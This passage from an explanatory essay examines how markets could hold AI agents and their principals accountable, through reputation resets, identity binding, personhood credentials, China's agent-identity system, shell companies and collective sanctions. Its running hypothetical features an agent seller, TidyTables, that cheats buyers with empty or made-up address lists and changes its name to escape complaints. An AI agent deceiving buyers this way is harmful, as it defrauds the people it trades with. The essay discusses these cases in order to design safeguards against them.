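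Hu and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide how small a change should count. An agent that stores something in its memory after every job would never build up a record. If each reset meant two more unpaid jobs, a principal that updated its software every twenty jobs would do a tenth of its jobs unpaid, and might put off security fixes. A complete reset would also help cheaters, since TidyTables could erase the complaints against it by changing one word of its prompt. Bad reports should therefore stay on record when a change resets the good ones.

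Any such rule requires someone to notice the change. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of what an agent executed. But many principals rent a model from another company and can't see when it changes, so they would need that company to provide part of the proof. A registry could at least ask principals to declare changes and treat undeclared changes as misconduct.

### Connecting an agent to its principal

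The table above assumes that the registry can identify each agent's owner. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term "identity binding" for checking the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the owner without showing the owner's name to other drivers. An agent could also be linked to several parties, such as the employee who used it and their employer.

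"Know Your Agent" checks apply the same idea to trade. A market could identify an agent's principal before admitting the agent, much as banks must identify their customers under "Know Your Customer" rules. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes controlled markets in which every agent must have a permanent cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. This includes agents that other agents create, so a principal could not avoid the requirement by having TidyTables launch CleanRows. After a serious breach, the market could revoke the agent's credentials, freeze its stake and examine its past deals.

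Such a market needs a central directory, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that anyone who takes control of the central infrastructure could disable its safeguards or turn them into a weapon. A market as open as x402 has no such directory. Reid and colleagues advise organisations in open environments to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, partly because they may not know whose agent it is.

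Card payments already provide some of this information. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two banks. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each recognise that an agent made the purchase, and the issuer knows the cardholder, who is the buying agent's principal. TidyTables is a seller, so a market would also need to know who receives the money.

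### Proving that a person stands behind the agent

A market may not need the principal's name if it can tell that two agents have the same principal. Personhood credentials, which Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe in *Personhood Credentials*, could make this possible. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person and gives each person only one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could also use their credentials to show that an AI agent acts for a real person.

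The credential produces a different pseudonym for each service. If the principal of TidyTables used it to register CleanRows in the same market, the market would see the same pseudonym and could refuse the new name. Another market would see a different pseudonym, so it could not link a bad report from the first market to the principal unless the two markets agreed to count as one service.

China has built a system that links agents to principals but hides the principals even from the services they use. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe it in four steps:

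1. A person proves their identity, including with a face scan, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry keeps the name and returns only a reference number.
2. The State Information Center, a separate government body, stores that number with the person's digital identifier. The person then links each agent to this identifier, without another identity check.
3. When a service asks, the agent proves that it belongs to a verified principal, but not which one.
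4. To find the principal, a legal authority must first obtain the reference number from the State Information Center, then the name from the ministry.

Companies prove their identity against the national business register instead. Registration is voluntary, but services can refuse unregistered agents. Yifan He and colleagues, who helped build the system, planned to launch it publicly in the third quarter of 2026 and give no figures on its use.

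This system would help a court find the principal of TidyTables but do little to support a boycott. Yifan He and colleagues concede that a service can't ban a principal, because the principal can register a new agent that looks unrelated. Buyers also can't combine reports about agents with the same owner. The State Information Center can cut off all of a principal's agents at once, but is supposed to do so only on a formal request from an authorised government agency. An agency is unlikely to make that request over a $2 address list. The system could support ordinary sanctions if it gave each market a pseudonym for the principal, as a personhood credential does. That would let a market connect all of a principal's agents, which the present design deliberately prevents.

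China has also begun to issue identity codes to agents. The new framework is meant to encourage companies to use agents by cutting costs and improving security, according to a June report, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). Officials had issued more than 2,000 codes by late July, according to *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026). It is unclear whether these codes use the two-agency system, and too few are in use to show much about whether such identities can stop cheating.

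### Rented credentials, shell companies and privacy

A principal that has lost its own credential can pay someone else to register its agents. Yifan He and colleagues expect a black market in such registrations, because every real-name registration system has produced one. The Chinese system checks a person's identity only once, and that person can then link any number of agents. A court would then trace TidyTables to a real person who had only lent their identity or had it stolen.

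Renting still costs money, so it works like an entry fee. If a credential rented for $20, for example, TidyTables would have to cheat ten buyers out of $2 each to cover the rent. It could do that in minutes if it could accept a thousand orders at once. The market therefore still needs to limit how much a new principal can sell, even after verifying the principal's identity.

Shell companies cause a similar problem without any false identity. The owner of TidyTables can form one company for that name and another for CleanRows. Both companies exist, so both pass a check on the legal owner. The market would have to identify the people who control each company, and they may use someone else's name too. A company with no money also has little to lose in court, so a deposit may protect buyers better than the company's registration number.

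Identity checks also exclude honest people. Some have no accepted documents, some can't use a face scan, and some live where no recognised issuer operates. Yifan He and colleagues note that an identity from the Chinese system would not automatically be valid abroad, because countries have not yet agreed to recognise one another's agent identities.

Public links between agents and owners would reveal a lot about whom a business deals with. *Binding Agent ID* lets anyone look up which user an agent belongs to, so a competitor could follow the market-research firm's agents from one supplier to the next. The Chinese system hides these links from businesses, but not from the state. Yifan He and colleagues acknowledge that a government that can compel both agencies can identify anyone, that no technical barrier prevents an improper request, and that the person identified is not told. They leave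 open whether courts in China restrain this power enough to justify the system.

### Punishing a group for one member's default

If buyers can't identify the principal, they may still know something about the group it belongs to. Medieval merchants sometimes faced the same situation. Avner Greif's *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* (2006) describes what he calls the community responsibility system. If a merchant from Florence borrowed in a foreign town and didn't repay, the lender's town could ask Florence to make him pay. If Florence refused, the town could seize the goods of any other Florentine there.

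The lender only needed to know that the borrower came from Florence. He didn't need to know the borrower's history or expect to meet him again. Other Florentines knew the borrower, could reach his property, and had good reason to make him pay because their own goods were at risk.

Suppose twenty sellers of address lists, each earning 80 cents a round, form such a community, and one of them cheats a buyer out of $2. If buyers refused to deal with anyone in the community for one round, its members would lose $16. They would do better to refund the $2 and then either recover the money from the cheat or expel the cheat. But they would also pay up to $16 to settle a false claim, so a dishonest buyer could extort money from them unless someone checked the evidence.

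Greif argues that the system declined as trade grew. In larger and more varied communities, it was harder to know fellow members and easier for outsiders to pretend to belong. Rich merchants also had more goods to lose and grew tired of answering for others. In 1275, an English statute banned seizing one English subject's goods for another's debt unless the owner had guaranteed the debt. How much medieval trade depended on collective responsibility is disputed, since the Champagne fairs, for example, had public courts.

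The size of the group matters for agents too. Suppose each member of a group receives a false complaint in 1% of rounds, and one complaint shuts out the whole group for a round. With a hundred members, buyers would shut out the group in about 63% of rounds even if everyone were honest. A member who cheated would raise that chance from 63% to 100%, so the threat would be only about 37% as strong as the same penalty on the cheat alone. Members with good prospects elsewhere would leave, and those with the least to lose would remain.

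Holding all of one principal's agents responsible is easier to justify because one party controls them all. It can also deter cheating that a penalty on a single name would not. In the earlier example, a seller that earned one cent a job could gain $1.20 by cheating and lose only 9 cents of future profit. If its principal also owns TidyTables, which has $7.20 of future profit, the principal would gain $2.40 by cheating under both names but lose $7.29 of future profit.

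Sanctioning all of a principal's names together doesn't deter it from cheating under all of them at once if each name earns too little. Twenty one-cent sellers with the same principal would together lose $1.80 of future profit. That loss would deter the principal from cheating under one name for $1.20, but not from cheating under all twenty at once for $24.

Even this kind of group can include innocent people. A company that hosts agents for its customers may register them all under its own name, so a ban on its agents would punish every customer for one customer's fraud. The penalty could still be useful if the host can identify and remove the cheat. In the Chinese system, agents created by a principal's agent can share that agent's cryptographic key, so their signatures look the same. Buyers then have to treat them as one agent, and the principal has to find out which one caused the harm.

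A shared source of funds is a much weaker reason for a joint penalty. Two customers of the same crypto exchange have probably never met, so neither can stop the other from cheating. The exchange could close a cheat's account, but buyers who refuse all its customers would greatly harm people with no influence over the matter.

Agents that run on the same model have even less in common. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. If 1% of the agents on one of these models cheated, refusing to deal with any of them would punish 99 honest agents for every cheat. A boycott would make more sense if one version of the model made up addresses no matter who used it, because the developer could fix the fault and would want its customers back. If the principals had told their agents to cheat, a new version might not help.

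Tomašev and colleagues point to company law as a model for groups of agents, because it usually makes the firm liable as a whole. A firm chooses its employees, supervises them and can dismiss them. Sellers of address lists could similarly form an association that refunds any buyer cheated by a member. Each member would then have a reason to inspect applicants and report dishonest members. NeatLists, the honest seller, might join if the association could test members' work and expel TidyTables after its first empty file.
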